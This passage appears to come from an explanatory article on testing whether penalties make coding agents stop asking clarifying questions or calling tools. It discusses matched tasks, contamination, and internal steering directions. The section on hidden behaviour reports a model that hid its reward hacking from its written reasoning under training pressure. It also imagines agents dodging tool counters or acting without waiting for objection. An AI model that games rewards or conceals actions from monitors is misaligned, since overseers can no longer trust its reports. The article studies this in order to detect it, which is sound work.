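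Trinh and colleagues check each task in two ways. Reference models must succeed no more than 5% of the time when they can't ask for help, which shows that the missing facts matter. At least one model must succeed close to 90% of the time when given those facts, which shows that the task isn't too hard. The two-folder task would fail the first check because a guess is right half the time. To fix this, a developer could use about 20 equally plausible folders, or keep two and score whether the agent asks instead of whether it succeeds. The checks should also include the agent under test, because the help it needs changes as it learns.

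Some needs appear only after the agent has started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A single-message test would therefore miss many of the times an agent should stop and ask.

Three further precautions affect how far anyone can trust the count:

- The question has to address the gap. Asking which version of Python to use doesn't protect the client's records. Trinh and colleagues have a separate model check each question against a list of the missing facts.
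- Stopping isn't the same as asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which varies the instructions in 69 families of server-maintenance tasks while keeping the safe action fixed, classifies inaction as clarification, refusal, deferment or empty output. It also counts actions on the wrong target separately.
- The surrounding software has to stay the same. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that assemble a model's context and run its tools. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of underspecified runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. A developer who changed the harness and the penalty together couldn't tell which had altered the rate.

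### Keeping the test out of training

If an agent has trained on a case where a behaviour is needed, it can pass that case without having kept the behaviour in general. It may have memorised that the second folder is the right one in one project, or learned to ask only in that project. Trinh and colleagues keep 100 of their 300 tasks private for this reason, and they avoided an older source of software problems because leading models had memorised many of them.

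Both tasks in a matched pair, and every reworded version of them, should go on the same side of the split between training and test tasks, so that no test task has a near copy in training. The tasks that need the behaviour may still all share an accidental cue, like the source tag that set off searches in Yang and colleagues' agents. Adding the cue to clear tasks as well would show whether the agent is responding to the cue rather than the need.

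Training still needs to include cases where the behaviour is needed, because replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones restored abstention in three of Shi and colleagues' four models. These cases should come from different task families than those in the held-out set. If a developer tries ten penalties and keeps the one with the best recall on the held-out set, that recall is probably inflated by luck, so the final recall should be measured on another set that wasn't used to choose the penalty.

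### Is the skill lost or inactive?

If recall has fallen, the agent may have lost the ability to perform the behaviour, or it may still have the ability but not use it. If the ability is lost, the agent needs retraining; otherwise, changing the threshold, prompt or software might restore the behaviour.

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied an extreme case of inactivity, which they call *tool suppression*. It has three conditions: the task requires a tool, the model can call the tool in other circumstances, and it answers without calling. They define the *tool invocation rate* (TIR) as the share of requests with at least one tool call, and the *suppression rate* as

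$$\mathrm{SR}=1-\frac{\mathrm{TIR}_{\text{constrained}}}{\mathrm{TIR}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The constraint was a required output format. Many companies have agents reply in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. With tools available and no required format, all seven models called tools in every run. When the format was required, GPT-5.4-mini still did, but the six open-weight models never called one. Their replies were still well formed, and some contained invented search results.

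The main comparison ran one prompt five times in each condition. By the formula above, seeing no calls in five runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. Li and colleagues also ran more than 200 varied requests on one of the Qwen models without seeing a call, which is much stronger evidence. They also found a cause that would make calls impossible. To guarantee valid JSON, the serving software blocks every token that would break the format. In the Qwen models, a tool call opens with a marker that isn't valid JSON, so the software blocks it.

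This explains why fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples changed nothing, and why calls stayed at zero even when the developer's settings demanded one. In some replies, the model said a search was needed but didn't make one. Li and colleagues suggest that models may also prioritise the format over acting. They base this partly on finding the same result in two serving frameworks, but both frameworks used the same engine to enforce the format. The blocked marker is therefore enough to explain the missing calls, at least in the Qwen models. Letting the model call tools first and applying the format in a second pass restored the invocation rate to 100%.

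No penalty was involved in this case, but to a developer who had just applied one, the symptoms would look exactly like extinction. Before blaming the penalty, it makes sense to run the pre-penalty agent in the same software, and to run the penalised agent without the required format.

The suppression rate can also measure the effect of a penalty, if every test case needs the behaviour and the baseline is the agent before the penalty. If the penalty turned agent A into agent B, the rate would be 1 − 5/90, or 94%. The developer can then make B ask questions and check whether they are good. Good questions would show that the skill remains, as it did when Che and colleagues forced answers from a model that had stopped giving them. A failure is harder to interpret, because the method of forcing may also be blocked, as it was in Li and colleagues' experiment.

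### An internal switch for tool calls

A developer with access to a model's internals can test for inactivity more directly. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept only pairs in which changing the verb had this effect.

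At each layer, a model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers. Gong and colleagues took this internal state, *h*, at layer 24, just before the first word of the reply, and averaged the difference over 300 pairs:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\big[h(x_i^{\text{write}})-h(x_i^{\text{discuss}})\big]$$

Here "write" and "discuss" each stand for a group of similar verbs. On 200 new pairs, adding μ to the internal state made the model start a tool call on every "discuss" request, and subtracting μ stopped the call on every "write" request. After rescaling, the same direction also controlled calls for web search, database queries and email.

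The effect was weaker in long customer-support conversations with many tools. In these conversations, subtracting μ prevented 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been plain text. A random direction of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Gong and colleagues found similar directions in six other models, though control was noticeably weaker in Granite-3.3-8B.

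They also found that when the model doesn't call a tool, it is often actively suppressing the call. The tool instructions alone gave the model a probability of about 0.85 of calling a tool on neutral requests. Verbs such as "discuss" cut this to 0.004. Switching off five of the internal features responsible for the suppression restored calls on 25.5% of the "discuss" requests.

If a penalty works by strengthening the same kind of suppression, the skill would survive it. Gong and colleagues didn't test penalised models, but a developer could adapt their method by measuring how far the agent's state lies along μ in both halves of each matched pair, before and after the penalty. If both halves have moved towards not calling and the gap between them remains, the agent still distinguishes the cases and has only become more reluctant to call. If the gap has closed, the agent has probably lost the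 ability to recognise the need, and adding μ would produce calls whether or not they were needed. The developer would have to estimate μ again after training, because training can change how the model represents the decision. They would also need to check the calls themselves, since Gong and colleagues measured whether a call began, not whether it was correct.

### Is the behaviour absent or hidden?

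A penalty can also teach an agent to avoid whatever the developer is counting. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes what happened when training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small run, separate from any production model, for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model takes shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task as intended.

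During training, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that hacking was becoming rarer.

If the 26% increase applies to the same hacks, those the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only about a tenth. The drop in vocabulary would then be much larger than even the drop in openly discussed hacks. In a comparable run after Google had stopped making the reasoning visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks.

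Like a shortcut developers want to eliminate, a behaviour they want to keep could continue in another form after being penalised. A coding agent penalised for each use of its search tool might download pages through a script instead, so the tool counter would read zero while the searches continued. An agent penalised for asking questions might write "I'll delete the second folder unless you object" and wait for a reply. This protects the folder as well as a question would, but a program looking for question marks would miss it. If the agent writes the same sentence and deletes the folder at once, the user has no chance to object.

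To tell these apart, a developer has to look at what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Huang and colleagues checked records of actions and the final state of the files, and Li and colleagues examined the raw output to make sure their software hadn't missed any calls. For the two folders, the log should show whether the agent waited for an answer before it deleted anything.
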